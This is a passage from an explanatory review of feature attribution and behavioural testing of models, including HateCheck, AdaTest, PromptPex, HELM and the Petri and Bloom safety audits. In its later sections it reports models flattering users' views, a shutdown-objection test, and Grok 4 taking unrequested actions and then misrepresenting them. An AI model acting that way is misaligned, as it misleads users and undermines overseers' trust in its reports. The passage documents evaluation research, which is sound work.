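Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate reasoning errors by GPT-4o mini. This case study shows that the method can work on a closed commercial model, but not how often it works. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) calls SPEX highly transferable in principle, but notes that SPEX's tests cover only a handful of datasets. It also questions one of the comparisons with human judgment, because the annotators marked separate pieces of text as relevant, while SPEX reports combinations. These papers don't test any of the four methods in the table on the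 leading models of late 2026, so the methods' accuracy on those models is uncertain.

### When explanations disagree

Besides these practical problems, two general results weakened confidence in feature attribution. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies who used methods such as LIME and SHAP daily. Twenty-two said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. They were concerned when methods picked different top features, ranked them differently, or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed, since the methods use different scales. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count toward a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

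The researchers turned these complaints into six measures and applied them to six methods: LIME, SHAP and four that use gradients. The methods disagreed severely on a neural network that sorted news sentences by topic. The researchers compared the 11 words that each method ranked highest, about a quarter of an average sentence. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of these words had the same rank in both lists.

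That measure is very strict. If two lists contain the same words in the same order, but one has an extra word at the top, every position differs and the agreement is zero. Less strict measures showed more agreement. Two of the gradient methods shared 61% of their top words, and LIME's ranking had a correlation of 0.4 to 0.6 with those of other methods, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The methods disagreed more on text than on tabular data, perhaps because a text has more features. On photographs, LIME and SHAP, which scored patches of the image, agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90. The gradient methods scored single pixels and mostly disagreed, and for one pair the correlation was only 0.001.

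LIME and SHAP could disagree and both be right, because they measure different things. LIME estimates how the output changes around one input, while SHAP divides the difference from an average output among the input's features. But users rarely know which measurement they need. In a follow-up study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on when the two differed. In 86% of the responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favorite method, or didn't know how to decide.

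*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. Users would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but explanations that agree can still be wrong.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some attributions can be useless for predicting how a model responds to a change in its input. The theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its average output for a set of comparison inputs, called the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, as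 does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. LIME isn't necessarily complete, so the theorems don't apply to it.

The first assumption is that the feature can vary over an interval around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside that interval. The second is that the family of possible models is flexible enough to combine the behavior in question near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption.

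Now suppose a user sees only the attributions and wants to know which of two behaviors the model has near the input, such as whether its output rises or falls with income. The theorem says:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Specificity is the user's worst-case chance of being right when the first behavior is true, and sensitivity is the worst-case chance when the second is true. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no way of reading the attributions is guaranteed to do better than a coin flip.

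In a hypothetical example, two models predict from income alone whether a bank will approve a loan. The baseline consists of two people, one earning $20,000 and the other $80,000. The applicant earns $50,000.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Income of $20,000 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Income of $50,000 (the applicant) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Income of $80,000 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Baseline average | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Attribution for income | +0.2 | +0.2 |

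Because there is only one feature, completeness fixes its score at 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 for both models. If each model changes steadily between these points, a raise would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B. The theorem shows that similar pairs exist for any two behaviors a user might want to tell apart.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patient survival. In general, a score of zero doesn't imply that a feature has no effect.

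The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that attributions usually fail in practice. The researchers therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular, three of images and none of text. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

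Several uses of attribution fall outside the theorems. Attributions work for linear models, and gradients correctly describe the effect of a sufficiently small change. The theorems also do not directly cover ContextCite's question, because they assume a feature that can vary over a range. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to features with more than a few distinct values, but a sentence in ContextCite is only present or absent. The "not bad" example shows that a weighted sum can still mislead in this setting, but users can measure how poorly the sum fits the model.

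They recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model many times. For example, they calculate that with about 20,000 queries, a test of whether a model responds to any of ten features would have over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, provided that the output can't change too abruptly. This takes a lot of computation, but it answers the user's question. It is also close to behavioral testing, where the tester chooses a change and observes its effect.

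Later work reaches similar conclusions by studying correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scoring features separately fails even for very simple functions if they contain a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. ContextCite similarly scores sentences rather than words. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. This is because equally good models can rely on correlated features to different degrees, so a ranking that is faithful to one model may be wrong for another.

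### Where people still use attributions

The clearest evidence of everyday use comes from tabular data. The data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed in 2022 used attributions to explain models to customers and managers, and their examples involved salaries, credit scores and bankruptcies. Bilodeau and colleagues list medical uses of SHAP and Integrated Gradients, including intensive care alerts and cancer diagnosis. *The Attribution Impossibility* shows that feature attribution still matters in finance in 2026. It includes financial case studies, a section on fairness audits, and a template practitioners and regulators can use to disclose how unstable an attribution is.

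Feature attribution suits models of tabular data better than it suits text generators. A loan model takes a few dozen inputs with fixed meanings and produces one number. A score for "income" therefore refers to the same thing for every applicant, whereas a score for the 40th sentence of a prompt applies only to that prompt. Researchers have still found problems with correlated features and disagreement between attribution methods in tabular data.

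Papers on language models, such as *SPEX*, now use LIME mainly for comparison, while researchers apply its idea of perturbing the input to other purposes. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) traces the idea to LIME and uses it to test the explanations that models write about their own answers. It changes the prompt or the model's written reasoning and checks whether the explanation is consistent with the effect of the change.

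Much of the research on why models behave as they do has moved from studying input words to studying internal activity. Butler and colleagues present the two approaches as complementary, with attribution identifying which combinations of inputs matter and research on internal mechanisms then examining what the model does with them. They also applied ProxySPEX inside Llama 3.1, switching off some of its attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) instead of hiding words.

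Anthropic's interpretability team has long tried to fully understand models' internal mechanisms. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has shifted toward work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so reading its outputs may reveal less.

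## HateCheck and AdaTest: test suites after CheckList

Research on explanations increasingly studies the internals of models, but HateCheck and AdaTest, like CheckList, need only black-box access. They address two problems that CheckList left to the tester: deciding what to test and writing enough varied cases.

### HateCheck: from interviews to 29 tests

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a test suite for models that detect hate speech, which they define as abuse aimed at a protected group or at people because they belong to one. They name CheckList as the most direct influence on its structure. CheckList starts from general language skills, but they looked for functions that matter for detecting hate speech, such as recognizing that a post quotes hate speech in order to condemn it.

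HateCheck bases the functions it tests on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organizations that work on online hate. Few had a technical background, but most had been targets of online hate. Several complained that moderation systems flag people who quote a hateful post to call it out.

The review and interviews produced 59 candidate functions, and the researchers kept 29. They dropped functions that involve images, other languages or a surrounding conversation, and those where people disagree about the right label. They left out humor, for example, because whether a joke is hateful is often a value judgment.

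Eighteen of HateCheck's 29 tests contain hateful sentences, and the other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble them. For example, "I love immigrants" differs from "I hate immigrants" by one word. In CheckList's terms, all 29 are minimum functionality tests.

Most of the 3,901 cases came from 460 templates, which the researchers filled with the names of seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people. Five trained annotators then labeled each case. For 99.4% of the cases, at least four of the five agreed with the intended label. The researchers removed the other 22 cases and all other cases from the same templates, which left 3,728. A similar check might have caught the mislabeled test in CheckList's released suites.

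### What the hate speech detectors got wrong

Röttger and colleagues tested two versions of BERT, trained on different collections of tweets, and two commercial moderation services, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. They queried the services in December 2020 and January 2021. The table shows the percentage of cases each system labeled correctly and gives an example for some of the tests.

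| Test | BERT A | BERT B | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful: "Immigrants are scum" | 91.4 | 80.7 | 98.6 | 10.0 |
| Harmless: "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful" | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Harmless: "No Muslim deserves to die" | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Hateful use of a slur | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Harmless use of a slur by the group it targets | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
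| Harmless swearing | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| All hateful cases | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless cases | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |

Perspective did very well on the hateful cases, scoring above 95% on 11 of the 18 tests, but the harmless cases show that it often flagged a hateful phrase regardless of the words around it. SiftNinja scored 96.2% on cases like "No Muslim deserves to die", but this isn't good evidence of understanding either, because it hardly flagged anything. A program that called every case hateful would get 68.8% of the whole suite right, more than either BERT model (63.2% and 60.2%).

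The detectors handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, so they weren't simply matching a list of bad words. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the detectors had partly learned crude rules, such as treating every slur as hateful. One possible cause is that the training data contained too few examples of people condemning hate for the detectors to learn to distinguish them from hate itself.

The two BERT models scored nearly the same on held-out tweets from their own collections, 70.8 and 70.3 out of 100 on a measure that weighs hateful and harmless posts equally. Their weaknesses on HateCheck were quite different. BERT A classified only 34.9% of the template cases about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% for every other group. BERT B did worst on cases about disabled people, at 37.1%. The models share an architecture, so the difference probably comes from their training data.

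A platform that removed everything Perspective flagged would have removed most of the posts condemning hate. Perspective returns a percentage, and the researchers chose 50% as the cutoff. A platform could set a higher cutoff, but it would then miss more hate.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the suite to ten more languages, with 36,582 cases. Native speakers adapted the English sentences instead of translating them literally, and the templates had separate slots for gender, number and grammatical case. A model trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese posts made the same kinds of mistakes as the English detectors. Its accuracy on sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die" ranged from 10.0% in Hindi to 43.6% in Mandarin. The labels are somewhat less certain than in English, because annotators disagreed more often and the researchers kept the disputed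 cases. The researchers blamed most of the disagreement on annotators who hadn't followed the guidelines. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) later used the suite to test a general chatbot.

### AdaTest's testing loop

HateCheck took months of expert work of a kind that few developers can afford, and its cases don't change when the language or the model does. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, turned to a language model for help. A person writes tests slowly but can quickly see whether a test makes sense, while a language model can write hundreds of tests but gets many of them wrong. Their system, AdaTest, combines the two in a loop:

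1. The user opens a topic with a few tests. Each one has an input and an expectation, for example that a sentiment model should not label "I am a black woman" negative.
2. The program puts about seven of these tests into a prompt for GPT-3, which writes 25 to 150 more. Tests that the target model fails or nearly fails tend to go last in the prompt, where they influence GPT-3 most.
3. The program runs the target model on the new tests and sorts them by how badly it fails, such as by the probability it gives to the wrong label.
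4. The user reads only the top few, rejects those with a wrong expectation, and files the rest under the topic or a new subtopic.
5. The accepted tests go into the next prompt.

Over several rounds, the suggestions move toward inputs the model gets wrong. In one session, a user began with "This is not good", and the sentiment model gave it a 0 probability of being positive. The user then accepted a suggested complaint about pizza, which scored 0.28, and one about Thai escargot, which scored 0.6. The next suggestion, "I didn't think the eggs were very good", scored 0.94, although it is just as negative.

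Microsoft's sentiment service had passed CheckList's fairness test, which uses sentences like "I am a black woman". When GPT-3 suggested new tests based on those sentences, one round was enough to find that the service labeled "I am a racial minority" negative. In the same round, GPT-3 wrongly proposed that "I am tired of being silenced" should not be negative, which shows why a person has to review the tests.

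AdaTest searches for failures, so the share of its tests that a model fails is not an estimate of how often the model fails in general, nor a fair way to rank models. Ribeiro and Lundberg found tests using Microsoft's service and then ran them on Google's. The immigration topic produced no failures at first, but one more round of suggestions, now aimed at Google's service, found that it labeled "I am an immigrant myself" negative. A fixed suite such as HateCheck is better for comparing models than AdaTest, which is better for finding what is wrong with one of them.

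### Experts and non-experts

Ribeiro and Lundberg compared AdaTest with CheckList by asking ten people with a background in machine learning and natural language processing to test two models. One was Microsoft's sentiment service, and the other was GPT-2, used as an autocomplete system. Each person worked on eight tasks of eight minutes, using AdaTest for half of them and a similar web interface for CheckList for the other half. After the researchers removed invalid tests and near-duplicates, the participants had found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest, and only one comparison favored CheckList, by a single test.

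The CheckList paper had already tested the sentiment service on some of these topics and reported failure rates of 4% and 0%. The participants still found many failures, often in small variations that a template can miss even when it produces hundreds of sentences. For example, the service correctly labeled "I really liked this place" positive but labeled "I really like this place" neutral.

The second study involved 24 Americans with no technical background, half of them progressive and half conservative. They looked for reasonable political statements that Perspective labeled toxic. They spent five minutes writing statements themselves, with the model's output updating at every keystroke, and then ten minutes using AdaTest. With AdaTest, they found about ten times as many failures per minute. Some of the gain may have come from practice, since AdaTest always came second, but Ribeiro and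 Lundberg estimate that practice accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most.

Participants also wrote statements on behalf of the political side they opposed. People on that side were only half as likely to say they might post these themselves. This supports HateCheck's approach of asking affected people what to test, because outsiders are poor at imagining what those people would write.

Both studies count failing sentences, and many failing sentences can share one cause, so "five times as many failures" doesn't mean five times as many separate problems. CheckList's user study instead counted bugs that participants considered worth fixing.

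### AdaTest's repair loop

In AdaTest's outer loop, the user trains the model on the failed tests and then returns to the testing loop to look for errors the training introduced. In one example, Ribeiro and Lundberg trained a sentiment model on neutral sentences about immigration that it had labeled negative. Afterwards the model wrongly labeled "I oppose the Muslim ban" neutral. They found this error in the next round of testing and corrected it with another round of training.

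They compared this procedure with training on CheckList's templates, using RoBERTa models for detecting duplicate questions and classifying sentiment. For each of six topics per task, one version trained on 50 template cases. The other trained on tests accumulated over about three or four rounds of AdaTest, an average of 42 per topic for duplicate questions and 56 for sentiment. Both versions also trained on ordinary data so that they wouldn't forget the task. The table gives their accuracy, in percent, after training on all six topics.

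| Data | Before | CheckList templates | AdaTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions, ordinary held-out data | 91.9 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| Duplicate questions, harder outside set (PAWS) | 44.4 | 32.9 | 53.8 |
| Sentiment, ordinary held-out data | 76.8 | 76.3 | 75.8 |
| Sentiment, harder outside set (DynaSent) | 62.0 | 63.0 | 67.0 |

The results on the outside sets are the most informative because neither the templates nor AdaTest produced those sets. Luz de Araujo and Roth later found that training on CheckList's suites did little for capabilities left out of the training, and the drop on PAWS shows that such training could substantially hurt performance. The AdaTest data improved both outside scores, but 53.8% is poor for a yes-or-no task, so the repaired model remained unreliable on hard pairs.

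Ribeiro and Lundberg also ran the original CheckList suites and counted a topic as broken if its failure rate rose above 20%. Training on templates often broke topics, while AdaTest rarely did. Stopping after AdaTest's first round also tended to break topics, which suggests that the repeated testing matters more than GPT-3's varied sentences. For example, a model trained on duplicate pairs such as "How do I become more patient?" and "How do I become less irritable?" began to treat "more patient" and "more irritable" as duplicates too. The CheckList suite had no test for that mistake, but AdaTest found it in the next round.

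The most practical evidence comes from a company team whose model detected tasks in emails and meeting notes. The team had already used CheckList to find bugs and GPT-3 to write extra training data. Two members spent an hour looking for bugs with AdaTest, and one spent about three more hours repairing the model. The team tested the model on two new datasets using F1, a score that penalizes both missed tasks and false alarms. The earlier GPT-3 data had raised F1 from 51.4 to 65.6 on one dataset and from 54.4 to 66.0 on the other. The AdaTest data raised it to 77.3 and 76.5. The team used GPT-3 both times, so the gain came from how they used it.

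*Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) argues that AdaTest inherits its language model's biases and doesn't account for how one concept interferes with another. Retesting catches some interference, but only in topics the user thinks to retest.

### What people and models each contribute

*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) found that AdaTest gave users too little control. Users could start a topic but not tell the language model what they wanted next. The extended version, AdaTest++, lets them request tests in ordinary words, shows all topics as a tree, and adds "Not sure" to the choices "Pass" and "Fail". Six researchers who study algorithmic harm tried an early version, and Rastogi and colleagues turned these researchers' strategies into reusable prompts for less experienced users.

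Six practitioners from a technology company then used AdaTest++ for half an hour each. Three tested Microsoft's sentiment service for bias, and three tested a question-answering bot built on GPT-3, which also suggested the tests.

| Average per person | Sentiment service | Question-answering bot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures found | 27.6 | 19.6 |
| Failures the person wrote | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| Share the language model wrote | 80% | 64% |

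The language model wrote most of the failing tests, but people supplied many of the ideas behind them. One participant noticed a children's math textbook nearby and tried arithmetic. Another requested news about female priests, expecting gender bias, and got two failures. The language model also produced tests nobody had requested, such as a question about the legal drinking age in Texas, which the bot got wrong.

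People also formed theories about why a model failed. One of the six researchers saw a sentiment model label "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and guessed that it would misread any sentence with a happy first half and an unhappy second half. But participants often looked only for evidence that supported their theory. Two who believed the bot couldn't do arithmetic didn't save the problems it got right. Another searched for bias against Mormons without trying comparable unbiased sentences. A tester who works this way may mistake a few scattered errors for a pattern.

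The "Not sure" option exposed gaps in the task. For example, participants couldn't decide whether a sentiment model should label "She is an illegal immigrant" negative. The study had no comparison group, so it shows how people worked with AdaTest++ but not whether they found more than they would have with AdaTest.

### Testing prompts without a correct answer

The models that HateCheck tests choose between two labels, but an assistant that shortens an email can write many acceptable versions. In their article on testing prompts, Ribeiro and Lundberg recommend checking properties that any good answer should have. For example, a shortened email should have fewer characters than the original, which a program can check. It should also keep all the important information, which they checked by asking a language model a yes-or-no question.

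They tried this with their ChatGPT email assistant on 60 emails. When they asked it to shorten the emails, it lost important information in 8.3% of them. They also tested a metamorphic relation by rewording the instruction to list the tasks in an email and checking whether the two lists matched, which they did not in 16.7% of cases. Another technique is to generate emails with a known task. They generated ten that each contained a reminder to water the plants, and the assistant reported no tasks in four of them.

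Ribeiro and Lundberg argue that a model can usefully judge its own output because judging is easier than writing. The judge can look at one property at a time, while the writer has to satisfy all of them at once. But they warn that not every judge can be trusted. GPT-4, for example, couldn't reliably tell which of two models had solved a quadratic equation better, even when it could solve the equation itself.

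They consider a false alarm worse than a missed failure, because no test finds every failure, but developers must be able to trust the ones it reports. This is harder when failures are rare. A failure rate of 8.3% is 5 of the 60 emails. If a judge caught all 5 but wrongly flagged 5% of the other 55, it would add about 3 false alarms, and more than a third of the reported failures would be mistakes.

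Once a test finds failures, they advise asking a language model for similar cases, as AdaTest does. They gave ChatGPT the emails that had lost information, and it guessed what those emails had in common and wrote new ones. The failure rate on the new emails was 23.5%. They acknowledge that they had too few emails to show that ChatGPT had found a real pattern.

### PromptPex

*PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, automates more of this work. It relies on the fact that a developer's prompt usually contains its own specification. One example in the paper asks a model to label a word's part of speech and says, "Return only the part of speech tag." PromptPex uses a language model to turn such a prompt into a description of valid inputs and a list of rules for the output, then writes tests for each rule.

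PromptPex also reverses every rule and writes tests for the reversed version. Reversing the rule that the output must be a single tag led to a test with the word "play", which can be a noun or a verb, so a model might return two tags. In experiments with 22 prompts and four models, tests from the reversed rules produced more violations than tests from the original ones. PromptPex as a whole produced more violations on every model than a carefully written prompt that simply asked for good tests.

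Another language model checks whether an output follows the prompt, but it is not given the input. It can therefore detect an explanation added to a part-of-speech tag, but not an adjective tagged as a noun. Sharma and colleagues describe this as testing compliance rather than correctness. They also treat more violations as a sign of better tests, although some violations could be the checking model's mistakes.

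They tried replacing the language model judge with ordinary code, using a tool called Hypothesis to generate up to 100 random inputs per prompt. This avoids the model's errors, but it worked badly for requests like rewriting a paragraph more clearly, because code can check whether the rewrite keeps the names but not whether it keeps the meaning.

PromptPex closely resembles the property tests that Ribeiro and Lundberg recommend, but there is no documented link between them. Sharma and colleagues name Pex, an older Microsoft program that generates tests for conventional software, as their inspiration, and they cite neither CheckList nor AdaTest. Both draw on software testing, which may be enough to explain the similarity.

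According to GitHub's *Models CLI now auto-generates test cases and an evaluator* (2025), ordinary developers can now apply the method to a prompt file with a single command, and can also have a model write a reference answer for each test. Microsoft has used its related tool for AI agents, Agent-Pex, to check more than 5,000 records of agents' actions.

### The CheckList package

CheckList's own software is out of date. Ribeiro and colleagues released ten versions between May 5, 2020 and May 24, 2021, and none since. Its instructions are still written for classifiers that return a label or probabilities, or for systems that pick an answer out of a passage. Its visual displays work only in an older form of the Jupyter notebook, a tool for running code in a browser.

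People still download Ribeiro and colleagues' CheckList package. In spring 2026, data.code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage* listed 1,510 downloads a month and four other packages that depend on it. Another count, 713 downloads a week, is about twice as high. Both figures are small, and automated installations may account for part of them. Someone uploaded the last version again under another name in November 2023, as listed on Snyk's *checklist-pattern* page, but that copy has had no further releases either.

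CheckList's method can be used without its software package. A developer can write a template in a few lines of code, and a language model can now supply the varied sentences that CheckList's word lists and RoBERTa suggestions were meant to provide. Newer test systems still cite the CheckList paper, including *AutoTestForge*, which tries to automate template writing, and *TAI3* (2025), which tests whether AI agents correctly interpret what a user wants. *TAI3* also cites HateCheck and AdaTest. A citation is weaker evidence of influence than HateCheck's explicit borrowing of CheckList's structure, but it shows that people building tests for agents still know the work.

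## Behavioral evaluation of current language models

*TAI3* is unusual among evaluations of current language models in citing CheckList. The best-known evaluations mostly cite other sources, although they have a lot in common with CheckList. They list capabilities, include easy questions that a model should never get wrong, and check whether an answer stays the same after a change that shouldn't matter or responds to one that should. They also use models to write tests, and compare rival companies' models through black-box access. Nearly all of these ideas are older than CheckList, so the similarities are weak evidence of its influence.

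### HELM and model-written tests in 2022

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), compared 30 models from 12 organizations. Like CheckList's users, they began with a grid of what they ought to measure. One side listed settings such as answering questions or summarizing news, and the other listed seven measures, including accuracy, robustness, fairness and toxicity. Before HELM, the average model had been tested in only 17.9% of the core settings, and HELM raised this to 96.0%.

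HELM measured robustness by adding typos and making other changes that shouldn't affect the answer. A model got credit for a question only if it answered every version correctly. This is stricter than CheckList's invariance test, which a model can pass by giving the same wrong answer twice. For changes that should affect the answer, HELM reused contrast sets from Gardner and colleagues. These are its closest counterpart to CheckList's directional tests, but they didn't come from CheckList, though Singh worked on both the contrast sets and CheckList.

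HELM took most of its questions from existing datasets, so it is closer to a large-scale measure of held-out accuracy than to a suite of narrow tests. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) used language models to write new questions. They produced 154 datasets, many consisting of statements that someone with a particular trait would agree with, and asked the target model whether it agreed. Crowd workers accepted 90% to 100% of the labels.

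One group of these tests put a short biography of the user before a question. In CheckList's terms, this is an invariance test, because a user's opinions shouldn't change a model's answer to a question about philosophy. Larger models more often gave the answer the user would have liked. Other tests included questions about whether the model would object to being shut down. Those results are harder to interpret, because a model's answers may not match what it would do.

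### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues built *Humanity's First Exam* from questions that people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the ones in front have no steam. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The researchers started with social-media posts that made fun of new models' mistakes. They expanded these into a pilot set of 500 prompts, labeled the skills each prompt required, and grouped the labels into 23 narrow skills. Every new question had to target only one skill so that a failure would be easy to diagnose, which is also CheckList's reason for testing one behavior at a time. But the list of skills comes from errors people had already noticed, and the finished exam covers those skills unevenly. Thirteen groups of questions test whether a model can follow strict constraints, two test causal reasoning, and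 none test analogies.

A question also qualified only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. The exam therefore leaves out easy questions that all five answered reliably, so its failure rates overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Four of the five models came from Google and Anthropic, which may have made the exam slightly harder for those companies' newer models than for OpenAI's.

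Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that human raters checked the questions. At least three of four raters answered each original question correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8%. So the questions are easy, but careless people still get some wrong. The best models scored higher than the raters' average on a single try, although the models' scores also cover variations of the questions.

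Each original question has three variations, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. This makes 136 families of four, or 544 prompts. The correct answer can differ between variations, so a model can't pass by repeating the same answer. In this respect the exam resembles contrast sets more than CheckList's invariance tests.

To pass a family, a model must answer all four prompts correctly in each of four tries, which takes 16 correct answers. According to Faisal, the researchers actually ran every prompt six times. The usual way to estimate the chance of four successes from six tries is

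C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where c is the number of correct answers and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A prompt with six correct answers scores 1. With five it scores 5/15, or one third, and with four it scores 1/15. One mistake in six thus costs a prompt two thirds of its score.

GPT-6.2 Astra did best, scoring 97.8% on a single try and passing 92.4% of families. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5% of families, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6%. The top five averaged 85.8%.

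All-or-nothing scores can make a model with rare, random errors look bad, as they did for the 20 rewordings in *The Wording Effect*. Astra's errors, however, were clustered. A model with an independent 2.2% chance of error on each answer would get 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time, but Astra did so 92.4% of the time. By a rough calculation from the formula above, all of Astra's errors came from at most 15 of the 136 families. A developer can therefore list and investigate the model's particular weak spots.

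Rojas (2026) warns in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy could fail most multi-step tasks as its errors compound. With 97% accuracy and independent errors, a model would fail more than half of all 23-step tasks. But if errors cluster, it will fail often on tasks that need one of its weak skills and much less often on the rest.

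Kelly and colleagues argue that the models have the ability but don't use it consistently, because even the weakest model could solve nearly every family when it needed only one success in several tries. I expect some of that is luck, since random guessing would get a yes-or-no question right at least once in four tries 94% of the time. Inconsistency is the better explanation for the top five models, which got nearly everything right on the first try.

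Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and more reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Rojas reports 316 prompts with images and 228 without. Even if every other error occurred on prompts without images, their error rate would be only about half that of prompts with images. CheckList tested only text, so the exam's headline figures reflect vision more than the language skills in CheckList's matrix.

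The researchers credit the idea of requiring repeated success to Yao and colleagues (2024), whose *τ-bench* tested customer-service agents. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of those tasks on a single try and had less than a 25% chance of completing a retail task in all eight tries. For the use of task variations, they cite studies such as *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024), which used templates to change the names and numbers in school math problems.

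### Petri and Bloom

Anthropic's *Petri*, released in October 2025, tests whether a model would deceive a user or help with a crime. It puts the model in a simulated situation and has another model judge how it behaves, because such behavior can't be checked against an answer key the way the exam's short answers can.

The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* describes how Petri works. A researcher writes a "seed instruction", which outlines a scenario in ordinary language. One scenario might give the target model private information that could clear somebody of wrongdoing. A second model, the auditor, talks to the target over many turns and invents the results of any tools the target uses. The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores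 it.

The first version of Petri had 111 seed instructions, which the researchers ran on 14 models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70. Two auditor models each ran every target through all 181 scenarios, and judge models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored the 362 transcripts per target. Using judges from three companies is a sensible precaution because Anthropic was comparing its own models with its rivals'. In the January results, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall, while Grok 4 stood out for taking unrequested actions and then misrepresenting them to the user.

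Petri explores many behaviors, while Bloom measures one that the researcher already has in mind. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, give the example of delusional sycophancy, where a model encourages a user's delusion. Bloom works in four stages:

1. A model reads the researcher's definition and any sample conversations, then writes a fuller description of the behavior and how it might arise.
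2. It invents scenarios, such as a user who believes they can communicate telepathically with their pet.
3. It plays the user in each scenario, adapting to what the target says. In this benchmark, a conversation had five turns.
4. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the target showed the behavior, and another model summarizes the results.

A conversation that scores 7 or more counts as showing the behavior, and the elicitation rate is the share of conversations that do. Gupta and colleagues compared 16 models on four behaviors, with three sets of 100 conversations for each pairing of model and behavior. They say that all four benchmarks took only a few days to devise, refine and generate.

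An elicitation rate has the same weakness as CheckList's failure rate, since both depend on which situations the tester includes. Anthropic calls Petri's mix of scenarios "largely arbitrary" and therefore considers its scores meaningful mainly for comparing models.

### How reliable is the grader?

CheckList's expectations were simple enough to check with a few lines of code, but Bloom's results depend on a model's judgment. To test that judgment, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand, then had 11 models score the same ones. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human scores, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. A Spearman correlation is 1 when two graders rank the transcripts in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

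A correlation of 0.86 is good, but with only 40 transcripts, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.92, by a standard approximation. The figure may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers had refined their prompts using mistakes made by these Claude models. A judge that scored everything two points too high could still have a perfect correlation, but it would put many more conversations over the threshold of 7. Gupta and colleagues therefore checked low, medium and high scores separately. Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently at the two ends of the scale, where agreement matters most for a yes-or-no count.

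Judge models scored each of 50 transcripts five times. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied much more. Consistency is useful, but a consistent judge can still make the same mistake every time. The Petri 2.0 report gives no figure for how closely Petri's judges agree with people, so there is better evidence for Bloom's grader.

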